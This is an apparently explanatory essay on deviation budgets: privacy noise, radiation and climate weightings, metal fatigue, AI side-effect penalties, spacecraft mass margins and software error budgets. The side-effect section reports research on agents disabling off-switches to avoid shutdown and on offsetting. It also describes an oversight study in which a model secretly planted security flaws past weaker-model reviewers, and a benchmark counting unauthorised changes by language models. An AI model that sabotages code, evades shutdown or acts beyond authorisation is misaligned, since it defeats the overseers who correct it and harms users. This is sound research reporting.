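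The Census Bureau has had to stop using a privacy budget for new publications. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order in force since 4 June 2026, forbids the Bureau to add noise to any statistical product. Differential privacy requires randomness, so new publications have no ε to add up. The Bureau must instead publish coarser figures, for instance by rounding or by merging small areas, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

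The department argues that noise had undermined confidence in the statistics. Some of the opposition rested on an error. Senator Jim Banks claimed in October 2025 that the method had given Democrats extra seats in Congress, but the state totals contained no such noise, as Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* points out. In MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, said that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and would lose a lot of detail.

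Salil Vadhan, who helped develop the advanced composition theorem and the first privacy filters and advised the Census Bureau, doubts that the permitted methods are safe. In Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, he says that people can often reverse-engineer coarsened and withheld figures, and that this weakness was much of the reason for research on differential privacy. Two rounded tables may each look harmless but together identify somebody, and there is no general rule for adding up what rounded tables reveal.

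According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the order does not affect data the Bureau has already published. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. A new administration could still revoke the order before the count.

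## Putting unlike deviations into one unit

Epsilon measures every query in the same unit, but an executor can deviate from a plan in many ways. During the migration of customer records, it might finish some steps late, send a message to the wrong customer and delete a record. To count all three against one budget, the company needs a conversion rate for each kind of deviation and a rule for combining the results. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, like the one for the steel plates, except that each weight is now the amount of the budget that one unit of a particular kind of deviation uses.

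Suppose the company assigns 1 point to an hour of delay, 5 to a misdirected message and 20 to a deleted record, and caps the total at 40. It has decided that 20 hours of delay are as bad as one deleted record. It has also assumed that the hundredth deleted record is no worse than the first, and that the order of events makes no difference. Radiation protection and climate policy both use weighted sums of this kind.

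### Sieverts and tonnes of CO₂

Physicists measure absorbed radiation in grays, where one gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. But a gray of alpha particles does more harm than a gray of gamma rays, and a gray to the lungs is more likely to cause a fatal cancer than a gray to the skin. ICRP, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, therefore uses a quantity called effective dose, in sieverts:

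E = Σ w(tissue) × w(radiation) × absorbed dose

The sum covers every sensitive tissue and every type of radiation. The radiation weight is 1 for gamma rays, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles. The tissue weights add up to 1, so 10 milligrays of gamma rays to the whole body give an effective dose of 10 millisieverts.

ICRP changed many of the weights in 2007. It cut the weight for protons from 5 to 2. The European Nuclear Society's glossary entry *tissue weighting factor* lists a fall from 0.20 to 0.08 for the gonads and a rise from 0.05 to 0.12 for the breast. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, ICRP lowered the gonad weight because surveys of the children and grandchildren of atomic bomb survivors had found no heritable effects. Suppose an engineer can place a shield in one of two positions. The first leaves the gonads exposed to 10 milligrays of gamma rays, and the second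 leaves the breasts exposed to the same dose. With the old weights, the effective doses are 2.0 and 0.5 millisieverts, so the second position is better. With the new weights, they are 0.8 and 1.2 millisieverts, so the first position is better.

Before the 2007 revision, the weight of some minor organs depended on how the dose was spread among the organs, so two exposures together could give a different total from the sum of each alone. ICRP dropped that provision and notes that effective dose is now additive. Because the tissue weights are averages over both sexes and all ages, the single number does not describe any particular person, and ICRP warns against using it to assess one person's risk.

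Climate policy converts greenhouse gases into tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. The usual conversion factor is the global warming potential, which is the heat a tonne of the gas traps over a chosen period divided by the heat a tonne of CO₂ traps over the same period. Zieger et al. (2025), in *Climate change metrics*, attribute the metric's wide use since the Kyoto Protocol to its simplicity.

Methane lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere, while much of the CO₂ stays for centuries, so methane's exchange rate falls as the period gets longer. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, counts one tonne of methane from fossil fuels as 29.8 tonnes of CO₂ over 100 years and 82.5 tonnes over 20 years. A gas company choosing between leaking one tonne of methane and emitting 50 tonnes of CO₂ should leak the methane by the 100-year figure but emit the CO₂ by the 20-year figure. Scientists can estimate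 both figures, but the choice between them depends on how much weight to give the next two decades.

The IPCC also gives a lower 100-year figure of 27.0, for cases where the ledger already includes the carbon in the methane. Methane turns into CO₂ when it breaks down, so using the higher figure in those cases would count that carbon twice. An agent's ledger could also double-count if it included both a mistaken deletion and the delay it caused.

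Even with an agreed period, the sum can misrepresent warming. A herd of constant size emits about as much methane each year as breaks down, so the methane in the air stays roughly level, but the herd's cumulative total in CO₂ equivalents grows every year. Agriland, a farming news site, quotes the IPCC's estimate that the 100-year figure overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature three- to fourfold over 20 years, and understates the effect of a new source four- to fivefold over its first 20 years. Lynch, Cain and colleagues recommend GWP* instead, which calculates methane's CO₂ equivalent mainly from changes in the rate of emission.

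### Metal fatigue as a test of addition

Metal parts crack under repeated loads that are each far too small to break them. Engineers have long used a weighted sum to predict when, and because they can test parts until they fail, they know how well it works. Suppose a new part would survive 1,000 cycles of a heavy load or 100,000 cycles of a light one. Miner's rule, which Milton Miner published in 1945 and Arvid Palmgren had applied to ball bearings in 1924, charges each heavy cycle a thousandth of the part's life and each light cycle a hundred-thousandth. The rule predicts failure when

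n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1

Here n is the number of cycles at one load, and N is the number that would break a new part at that load alone.

The exchange rates come from direct measurement, but the sum is still unreliable. Textbooks commonly give values at failure between about 0.7 and 2.2, and some tests fall well outside that range. One reason is that damage depends on the order of the loads. Heavy cycles can start a crack early, and light cycles that would barely have harmed a new part then make it grow. If the light cycles come first, they do little damage before the heavy ones begin.

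A later formula by Manson and Halford includes this effect for a part that goes through n₁ cycles at one load and then runs at another until it fails:

n₂/N₂ = 1 − (n₁/N₁)^((N₁/N₂)^0.4)

If the part spends half its life under the heavy load first, it has only about 10% of its life left under the light one, and the sum at failure is 0.60. In the opposite order, it has nearly 99% of its life left under the heavy load, and the sum is 1.49. The formula is also a simplification, since an occasional heavy load can slow the growth of an existing crack by squeezing the metal around its tip. Many designers keep Miner's rule because it is easy to use, but allow a sum of only about 0.5.

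Order matters for software as well. If an executor deletes a file and then switches off the backups, the company can restore the file from the last backup. If it switches off the backups first, any work saved to the file after that is lost when the file is deleted. A weighted sum gives the same total for both orders.

### Measuring an agent's side effects

The company chose its three kinds of deviation in advance. A robot carrying a box across a room should avoid breaking a vase on the way, but nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Around 2018, researchers began looking for a measure of side effects that doesn't need such a list.

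Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could still expect for that goal after taking action a in situation s. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

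The agent then maximises its ordinary reward R minus a scaled penalty:

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Suppose an agent stands next to a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door, and earns a reward of 1 for getting the floor painted. The four goals in the penalty are a painted floor, a clean floor, being in the closet and being outside it. If the agent does nothing, all four remain attainable, so the scale is 4. Knocking over the bucket rules out a clean floor and incurs a penalty of 1. Entering the closet rules out both painting the floor and being outside, and incurs a penalty of 2. With λ = 0.67, painting scores 1 − 0.67 × 1/4 = 0.83 and entering the closet scores −0.34, so the agent paints the floor and stays out of the closet.

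The penalty also counts increases in ability. Otherwise an agent could escape shutdown without penalty, since staying switched on makes almost every goal easier to achieve.

Turner and colleagues chose the other goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their small test worlds. But the choice of goals still determines how much each kind of side effect counts. If nine goals concern vases and one concerns customer records, vases will usually count for more. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Deleting a customer's record may leave the executor just as able to pursue its goals but the customer less able to pursue theirs.

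Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the situations that an action puts out of reach. With s for the current state and s′ for the baseline, the state to compare it with, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, and the sum covers all |S| possible states. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to improve on a simpler measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline, which gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

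Relative reachability does rise with each broken vase, but by less each time. Three vases that can each be whole or broken have eight possible states. If R is 1 for any state the agent can reach and 0 for the rest, breaking the first vase rules out four states, for a penalty of 0.5. The second rules out two more, for 0.25, and the third one more, for 0.125. In a room with a hundred vases, the first adds 0.5 and the other 99 together add less than that. Each further vase an agent breaks would therefore use up less of a budget measured in this unit.

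### The choice of baseline

The penalty also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore the sushi once the customer eats it. A baseline in which the agent had never acted solves this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But if an agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt, this baseline counts the saved vase as a deviation, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty, which is known as offsetting.

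Both groups therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it later. But this *stepwise inaction* baseline can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is not yet broken. When it later falls, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the baseline already includes the fall.

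Turner and colleagues give an example in which the penalty is far too small. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only other goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at the first step gains almost nothing compared with waiting, because the agent could still disable it at the second. The penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future rewards. This is 250 at the value they used in their experiments, 0.996. They fix the problem by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing after the action, and comparing that with doing nothing from the start.

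Radiation protection counts delayed exposure in advance. If a worker inhales a radioactive substance that will stay in the body for decades, ICRP assigns the dose expected over the next 50 years to the year of the intake. This requires a reliable forecast. Biologists can make one for many radioactive substances, but an agent may not have one for the effects of changing somebody's database.

### A budget in impact units

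None of these penalties is a budget by itself, because an agent with enough to gain can pay any finite price. In 2018, Turner proposed an early version of attainable utility preservation that did have a cap. The designer builds a device that makes one paperclip on a signal from the agent, and the penalty for sending that signal defines one "impact unit". The designer then allows the agent N units, and the agent scores each plan as

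utility − total penalty / (N × impact unit)

Since utility is never more than 1, a plan with a penalty of more than N impact units always scores below zero, and the agent does better by doing nothing. In the paint example, Turner averaged the penalty over the four goals, which gives 1/4 for painting and 1/2 for entering the closet. If the impact unit is 1/2 and N is 1, painting uses half the budget and entering the closet uses all of it.

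The proposal also had to keep a running total of penalties. If the agent counted only the penalties in its current plan, it could press a risky button, fail to get what it wanted, make a new plan and press again without limit. Turner therefore subtracted all past penalties from the score of any plan that involved further action, and cleared them only at the end of a very long period, such as a century. An agent might also try to make the paperclip signal more disruptive, since a larger unit would make the penalties for other actions smaller. To prevent this, he suggested setting a prohibitive penalty for any action expected to enlarge the unit and using the smallest value measured so far.

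Splitting an effect into small steps does not reduce the total penalty if each comparison begins where the last one ended. Moving from 10 to 4 in one step gives a penalty of 6, and moving from 10 to 7 and then to 4 gives 3 + 3. But the stepwise baseline does not link comparisons this way when the agent could take the next step later anyway, as with the off-switch, so the agent may be penalized only for a series of short delays. Splitting would also reduce the total under a rule that adds squared charges, as the newer privacy filter does, since ten steps of one unit would total a tenth as much as one step of ten.

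The designer also has to choose N without knowing what it will permit. Turner advised starting with a small value and raising it slowly until the agent became useful, although he acknowledged that nobody would know which new plans the next unit allowed before trying it. The 2019 version has no N or running total, only the weight λ.

### From gridworlds to language models

The early experiments used gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues ran tests in five of them, with at most 20 steps per run, to see, for example, whether an agent would push a crate into a corner or bump into a person. Their agent that learned without a model of its world failed the off-switch test because of the delay problem. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and attainable utility, when combined with the stepwise baseline, avoided interference,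 offsetting and insensitivity to the size of an effect. They considered this a bare minimum, not a solution.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty to language models. They replaced the Q-values for a set of goals with scores that ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave each proposed action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between those scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action.

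The test used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough patch served as the baseline.

| Choice of patch | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| With the penalty, target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
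| Always the least thorough | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The method met its safety target but solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than always choosing the minimal patch. One possible reason is that the penalty applies to any difference in score, even when the reviewers much prefer a patch to the baseline.

The target is a rate, not a total, so at 5% an agent may deploy about 500 flawed patches in 10,000 tasks. The method raises λ after each flawed patch and lowers it after each sound one. At that target, 19 sound patches cancel the effect of one flawed patch. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this approach is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

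A simpler unit is the unauthorised change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the models should have asked before acting. On the other tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

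Unauthorised changes are easy to count because software can compare the log with the list. But an unwanted comment on an internal ticket counts as much as cancelling a series of meetings. The benchmark also records whether a change was visible outside the workspace. About half of the violations were, and a company could set a separate limit for those.

### One budget or several

A single budget allows any trade that fits under the cap. An executor that finishes on time and sends every message correctly can delete two customer records and stay within the company's 40 points. The managers who approved the cap may have expected a few late steps and a stray message, and would never have agreed to lose two records in exchange for finishing on time.

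Separate budgets prevent that trade and need no exchange rates. The company could allow 20 hours of delay, four misdirected messages and one deleted record. But an executor can use all three allowances in full, which comes to 60 points on the original scale, and this total rises with each kind of deviation the company adds. The company can avoid both problems by keeping the overall cap as well.

| Rule | Most records deleted | Highest total |
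|---|---|---|
| One cap of 40 points | 2 | 40 points |
| Three separate caps | 1 | 60 points |
| Separate caps and the overall cap | 1 | 40 points |

In radiation protection, ICRP sets limits on the dose to particular tissues as well as on effective dose, which is a weighted sum of tissue doses. Effective dose measures the risk of cancer and heritable harm, and it can stay low even when the dose to the skin is high enough to cause a burn. The tissue weight for skin is 0.01, so a dose of 1,000 millisieverts to the skin alone adds only 10 millisieverts to the effective dose.

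The same choice arises between a penalty and a constraint. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can within an allowed loss of performance. The paper's own design reverses this order. The agent first rules out actions that would unacceptably harm the people it affects, then pursues its objective using the actions that remain. Similarly, a company that would not lose a customer's record to save any amount of time can set the cap on lost records at zero and use points only for delays and messages.

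## Holding back a reserve: margins in spacecraft and aircraft development

If the company expects ordinary delays and mistakes to use 38 of the executor's 40 points, one misdirected message will put the executor over the cap. The company would be safer approving a plan that it expects to use fewer points, and keeping the rest for problems nobody foresaw. Spacecraft projects keep a similar reserve of mass, electrical power and computing capacity. A rocket can lift only so much, and most spacecraft end up heavier than their designers first estimate, so a design that starts out using the rocket's full capacity will probably become too heavy.

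### From the estimate to the limit

The usual terms come from *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2015), a standard of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). Suppose engineers estimate that a new satellite will weigh 800 kg without fuel, and the rocket leaves room for 1,100 kg.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mass | The estimate for the current design | 800 kg |
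| Growth allowance | The increase that past projects lead engineers to expect | 120 kg (15%) |
| Predicted mass | Basic mass plus growth allowance | 920 kg |
| Allowable mass | The limit, usually set by the rocket | 1,100 kg |
| Margin | Allowable mass minus predicted mass | 180 kg |

The project expects to use the growth allowance. Only the 180 kg margin is a reserve, for solving problems and changing the design.

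Engineers add growth allowances together directly. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018), the US Air Force's version of the standard, separates these allowances from uncertainties such as measurement errors and manufacturing tolerances. Engineers may combine those uncertainties by root-sum-square.

A margin's percentage depends on what engineers divide it by. The satellite's 180 kg margin is 22.5% of the basic mass, 19.6% of the predicted mass and 16.4% of the allowable mass. AIAA's formula uses the basic mass, but formulas for other resources differ, even within one organisation. Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) define the mass margin as a percentage of the basic mass, and the power margin as a percentage of the power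 available. If the satellite is expected to need 800 watts and its solar panels supply 1,000, the power margin is 20%, although the panels supply 25% more than the expected need. By the same method, a 50% margin on processor time means the software could take twice as much as expected before reaching the limit. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2025) advises engineers to state the formula whenever they quote a margin.

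### Why the required margin shrinks

A project passes through several formal reviews, and the required margin falls from one to the next. At the preliminary design review, engineers defend the overall design, and at the critical design review they show that it is detailed enough to build. The AIAA figures below are the minimums for a "green" grade in the standard's example risk assessment, and all the percentages are of basic mass.

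| Stage | AIAA growth allowance | AIAA margin | JPL margin | Goddard margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early review or go-ahead | 15% | 15% | 23% | 15% |
| Preliminary design review | 12% | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Critical design review | 7% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Design release or start of assembly | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Launch | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The example satellite's 22.5% margin is comfortably above Goddard's early minimum but 4 kg short of JPL's. The Air Force accepts an early margin of 8%, about half the usual, if more than half of a satellite's mass is proven parts that need no changes.

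The percentages fall because engineers learn more about the satellite. They first guess the mass of a bracket, then calculate it from a drawing, and finally weigh it. There is also less time left for someone to add a requirement or discover a fault. JPL describes the margin as following a planned "glide slope" down to launch.

Some margins never reach zero, because engineers send new software to spacecraft in orbit, although they can't add a bracket there. Goddard also notes that most missions outlast their planned lifetimes. Its guidelines therefore call for 30% of processor time and working memory to be free at launch. Memory that can't be rewritten in flight may be completely full.

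### Who may release the margin

Goddard gives each instrument and subsystem an allocation that must cover its predicted mass, including growth. A team that expects to exceed its allocation must tell the project and start working on the problem. The extra margin for "unknown unknowns" belongs to the whole mission, because a single pool can be smaller than the sum of separate ones. Suppose ten teams might each miss their predictions by 10 kg. Separate reserves would total 100 kg, but if the errors are independent and centred on the predictions, a shared reserve of 32 kg gives similar protection. The shared reserve would be too small for a surprise that affects every team, such as the discovery that the spacecraft will face a harsher environment.

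At JPL, higher management can also hold back part of the allowable mass before dividing the rest among the teams. JPL calls this part the reserve, a word that Goddard forbids for mass margins. The launch provider may also hold back some of the rocket's capacity, which the project cannot count as its own.

A JPL project can continue after missing a required margin. If it has a plan to recover by the next review, it reports the shortfall and defends the plan before the review board. Otherwise it needs a waiver, which several managers and JPL's chief engineer must usually agree to.

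### Reading the depletion curve

A depletion curve shows how much of the original room for growth should remain at each stage. The example satellite starts with 300 kg between its basic and allowable mass. Under an earlier edition of the AIAA standard, 70% of that, or 210 kg, should remain at the preliminary design review, so the basic mass should be no more than 890 kg. If the basic mass has reached 950 kg, only 150 kg remains. The satellite is still well under its limit, but it has used half its room for growth with most of the schedule left. The remaining 150 kg is 15.8% of the new basic mass, which AIAA grades yellow, between green (above 21%) and red (13% or less).

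The grade for the margin alone is easier to manipulate. With a growth allowance of 12%, the satellite at 950 kg has a margin of 36 kg, or 3.8%, which is red. If the engineers decide that 9% is enough, the margin rises to 6.8% and becomes yellow, although the satellite's mass hasn't changed. The combined figure stays at 15.8%. The Aerospace Corporation's *Mass Properties*, a checklist for people who oversee contractors, tells them to have the contractor justify its growth allowances at each major review by showing how mature the design is.

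Real spacecraft use up their reserve sooner than the AIAA curve assumes. *Satellite Mass Growth* (MacKenzie and Burgess, 2016) compared the curve with records from 15 programmes of the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) followed ten NASA missions launched from 2000 to 2007. The last column is calculated from their averages.

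| Stage | Room left on the AIAA curve | Growth still to come, 15 programmes | Growth still to come, ten NASA missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Preliminary design review | 70% | 48% | 56% |
| Critical design review | 40% | 25% | 28% |
| Launch | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The two sets of records agree fairly well, though their starting points differ. A project with typical timing would therefore fall below the AIAA curve early, even if its total growth would fit within its margin. That would be a false alarm, but few of these projects seem to have had that much margin.

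### How much spacecraft grow

The ten NASA missions grew by an average of 43% in mass and 42% in power, against a common guideline of 30% for both. By the critical design review, the average mission had already grown by 31%, enough to use up a 30% reserve. That review comes about 39% of the way through the schedule in the figures MacKenzie and Burgess use.

The averages combine parts that grew by very different amounts. Instruments grew by 67% and structures by 60%, but communications equipment and onboard computers grew by only 6% each. Changes in thermal equipment ranged from an 11% loss to a 220% gain. Freaner and colleagues had complete records for only these ten missions and did not offer their figures as definitive guidelines.

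In the military data, growth depended on how the government awarded the contract. MacKenzie and Burgess studied individual units, such as batteries and electronics boxes, from 21 contracts. The table shows the average growth they found for entirely new designs.

| Unit | AIAA growth allowance | Follow-on contract | Competitive contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures and mechanisms | 25% | 46% | 89% |
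| Battery | 25% | 43% | 82% |
| Electronics over 15 kg | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Wiring | 60% | 43% | 82% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIAA, since the actual growth includes the effect of requirements that customers refined or added later, which the allowance does not cover. Those changes alone would not explain why mass grew nearly twice as much on competitive contracts as on follow-on contracts. MacKenzie and Burgess suggest that contractors on follow-on work know the hardware better and have less reason to bid with an unrealistically light design. Even among units that were supposed to need no new design, most changed, and most of those that changed became heavier.

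NASA has known since at least the 1970s that vehicles gain weight during development. Heineman and Livingston (1976), in *Mass Properties*, put the usual weight growth of aerospace vehicles at 5% to 50% and chose 50% for a proposed solar power satellite. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* (2020) still had to recommend that the agency maintain and expand a shared database of mass growth and require the AIAA standard in its contracts.

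### The F-35B in 2004

The F-35B is the version of the F-35 fighter that takes off from short runways and lands vertically, so its engine has to hold up the whole aircraft. StrategyPage (2004), a military news site, reported that it was about 3,300 pounds, or 11%, over its target empty weight of 30,697 pounds. The other two versions were about 5% over their targets.

Managers had been warned. Trimble reported for FlightGlobal that the F-35B was still too heavy after four of the five weight reviews planned before the programme fixed the airframe design. The problem threatened all three versions. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Joint Strike Fighter under attack on Capitol Hill*, Air Force Secretary James Roche told senators that the F-35 programme could not really proceed if the F-35B proved impossible to build.

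Steven Enewold, the programme's director, and others concluded that the F-35 was not ready for its critical design review. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-35, Ready for Prime Time?*, the review, first flight and entry into service all slipped by one to two years. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, put 550 engineers on the weight problem. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Weight Watchers*, a team of independent reviewers expected that redesign could remove at most two thirds of the excess weight.

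Lockheed Martin's *With Weight Issues Resolved, F-35 Focus Turns To Production* (2004) announced that engineers had cut more than 2,700 pounds, about 82% of the excess, from the estimated weight of the aircraft, which had not yet flown. Better propulsion made up for another 600 pounds. Thrust could substitute for weight reduction because, as a British defence minister had explained in Hansard (2004), the requirements were for performance, and the 3,300 pounds was the excess at the current thrust and drag. The weight limit was therefore partly a conversion of performance requirements into pounds, like the weights in a points budget, and the programme met it partly by improving propulsion so that a heavier aircraft could perform as required.

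At the end of 2004, Lockheed Martin warned that serious problems in a programme as complex as the F-35 could arise "with remarkably short notice". A depletion curve can't be used to predict a sudden jump, but the F-35B's weight had been visible in several reviews. One Lockheed Martin official told Trimble that moving the F-35B later in the schedule would give more time to improve its propulsion.

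### Hidden reserves and visible ones

A team that fears losing its margin can hide some in its estimates. Suppose the engineers who design the satellite's parts quietly add 10% to every estimate, the subsystem leaders add another 10%, and the spacecraft manager adds 10% more. The 800 kg satellite then appears as 1,065 kg, only 35 kg below the limit. The project might drop an instrument unnecessarily because nobody can see the 265 kg of hidden margin.

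Goddard and JPL try to prevent this by requiring that the basic mass estimate exclude any allowance for growth. At Goddard, the engineer responsible for each item adds the growth allowance once, based on the type of hardware and the maturity of its design, and managers may not impose one. Separating the two also exposes the opposite fault, where a team makes its design look light to win a contract.

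But someone will always have a use for an openly declared margin. A scientist who knows of 180 spare kilograms may ask for a larger telescope in the first year, leaving no mass to strengthen a weak strut in the third. If higher management holds the margin and releases it in stages, such requests are harder to grant, but this does not settle which uses are wasteful. According to JPL's design principles, ample margins let engineers choose between designs without lengthy studies and keep one change from forcing many others. A heavier bracket that saves a month of analysis may therefore be a good use of the margin. JPL also says that its limits do not imply that projects always use up their margins. An AI agent that gains from every bit of permitted deviation might be less likely than these projects to leave any unused.

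Records of final mass don't show whether a project needed to grow or merely had room to. For the twin STEREO solar observatories, the dry mass in the project's figures rose from 134 to 421 kg between a 1997 concept and launch, and the mission moved from a Taurus rocket to the larger Delta II. The larger rocket may have accommodated a design that had already outgrown its limit, given it room to grow, or both. The estimated cost rose from $299 million, including a 20% reserve, to $551 million.

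Data on cost reserves are no clearer. The National Academies report no discernible correlation between the cost reserve a project planned and how well it kept to its costs. Larger reserves might still prevent overruns or encourage spending, since managers may give larger reserves to riskier projects, which could hide either effect. For 30 NASA science missions, the Academies also report little or no correlation between growth in mass and growth in cost, so a healthy mass margin is little evidence that costs are under control.

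Cost also follows a different curve from mass. In Freaner and colleagues' ten missions, the average overrun beyond the original budget and its reserves was 13% at the preliminary design review, 20% at the critical design review and 76% at launch. Reserves that shrink as a share of the remaining cost would run out just as most of the bills arrived, so Freaner and colleagues suggest increasing the share over time. They also suggest that costs may grow earlier but go unnoticed until later. In that case, releasing money sooner might help teams fix problems while they are still cheap to fix.

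## Deciding what happens as the budget is spent: error budgets in software operations

A satellite's mass margin has to last only until launch, but a website may run for years while its developers keep changing it. Its allowance for failure therefore has to refill, and its operators need a rule for when it runs low. At Google, site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep services running, call this allowance an error budget.

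*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on software operations, distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A service level indicator is a measurement, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective is the target for that measurement, such as 99.9% over 30 days. A service level agreement is a contract that gives customers something, often a refund, if the service misses a target. The error budget is the amount of failure the objective allows, here 0.1%, which is 43.2 minutes of downtime out of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days.

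Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because a global service is nearly always working somewhere. If a million requests arrive during the period, the same objective allows 1,000 errors. With steady traffic, a fault that makes half of all requests fail for ten minutes uses as much of the error budget as a five-minute total outage.

### The dispute between developers and operators

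Companies judge developers largely by how fast they release new features, and SREs by how reliably the service runs. These aims conflict because releases can break things. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes. Developers also know more about the effort behind a release, while SREs know more about the state of the running service. Google's *Embracing Risk* warns that any informal compromise between them may depend on who negotiates better.

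With an error budget, product managers set the objective and a monitoring system measures performance against it. Developers may release new versions as long as budget remains. When little is left, they have their own reason to test more carefully, since another outage would delay their next launch. Google says this works only if SREs have the authority to stop a launch.

A reliability objective of 100% would leave no error budget and so no room for releases. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls 100% the wrong target for "basically everything" except pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, where one failure can kill someone.

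### Burn rates and alerts

The engineers repeatedly measure the indicator, compare it with the objective, decide whether something has to change and, if so, change it. They also track how fast they are spending the budget, because waiting until it runs out would mean always acting too late. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate that the objective allows. A 30-day budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10. In a total outage of a service with a 99.9% objective, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes.

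The share of the budget that a fault has used is

burn rate × duration / length of the budget period

An hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses 14.4 × 1/720, or 2%, of a 30-day (720-hour) budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends this as the first threshold for paging an engineer to deal with the fault at once. For slower losses, a ticket for the next working day is enough.

| Long period | Short period | Burn rate | Budget used | Response |
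|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket |

A single alert threshold would miss some serious faults. If the only alert went off at a burn rate of 36 over an hour, a fault with a burn rate of 35 would never trigger it, yet would use up the whole budget in less than a day.

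Each alert fires only if the burn rate is above the threshold over both the long and the short period. Suppose 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, which is a burn rate of 150. The one-hour average passes the threshold of 14.4 after almost six minutes, when 2% of the budget has gone, and the system pages an engineer. The one-hour average stays above 14.4 for 54 minutes after the fault ends, because the hour still includes the failed requests. The five-minute average falls below the threshold within five minutes of the fault ending, which stops the alert. But a five-minute average alone would page engineers for minor faults, since five minutes at a burn rate of 14.4 uses only 0.17% of the budget.

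Google advises against the simpler method of alerting only after the error rate has stayed too high for a set time, because any brief recovery restarts the timer. If the set time is ten minutes, a service could fail completely for five minutes out of every ten without triggering an alert, even though each failure would use almost 12% of the month's budget. AI safeguards that erase their record of risk at the end of each task have a similar weakness.

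Alerts also fail when the budget is very small. An objective of 99.999% allows 26 seconds of complete outage a month, which is shorter than the interval at which many monitoring systems collect data. Google suggests protecting the total budget by limiting each change to 1% of users at first. A change that fails completely for those users would take 43 minutes to use up the budget, which is long enough for someone to withdraw it.

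If a service receives ten requests an hour, a 99.9% objective allows only seven failures in 30 days, so one failed request uses 13.9% of the budget and immediately pages someone. An executor that carries out a 40-step plan once provides even less data, so its first bad step could be the only warning.

### A published policy

Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends that product managers, developers and SREs approve a written policy stating what must happen when the budget runs out and who must do it. Thurgood's example policy covers a mobile phone game with a four-week budget.

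| Situation | Required response |
|---|---|
| The service meets its objective | Releases continue as usual |
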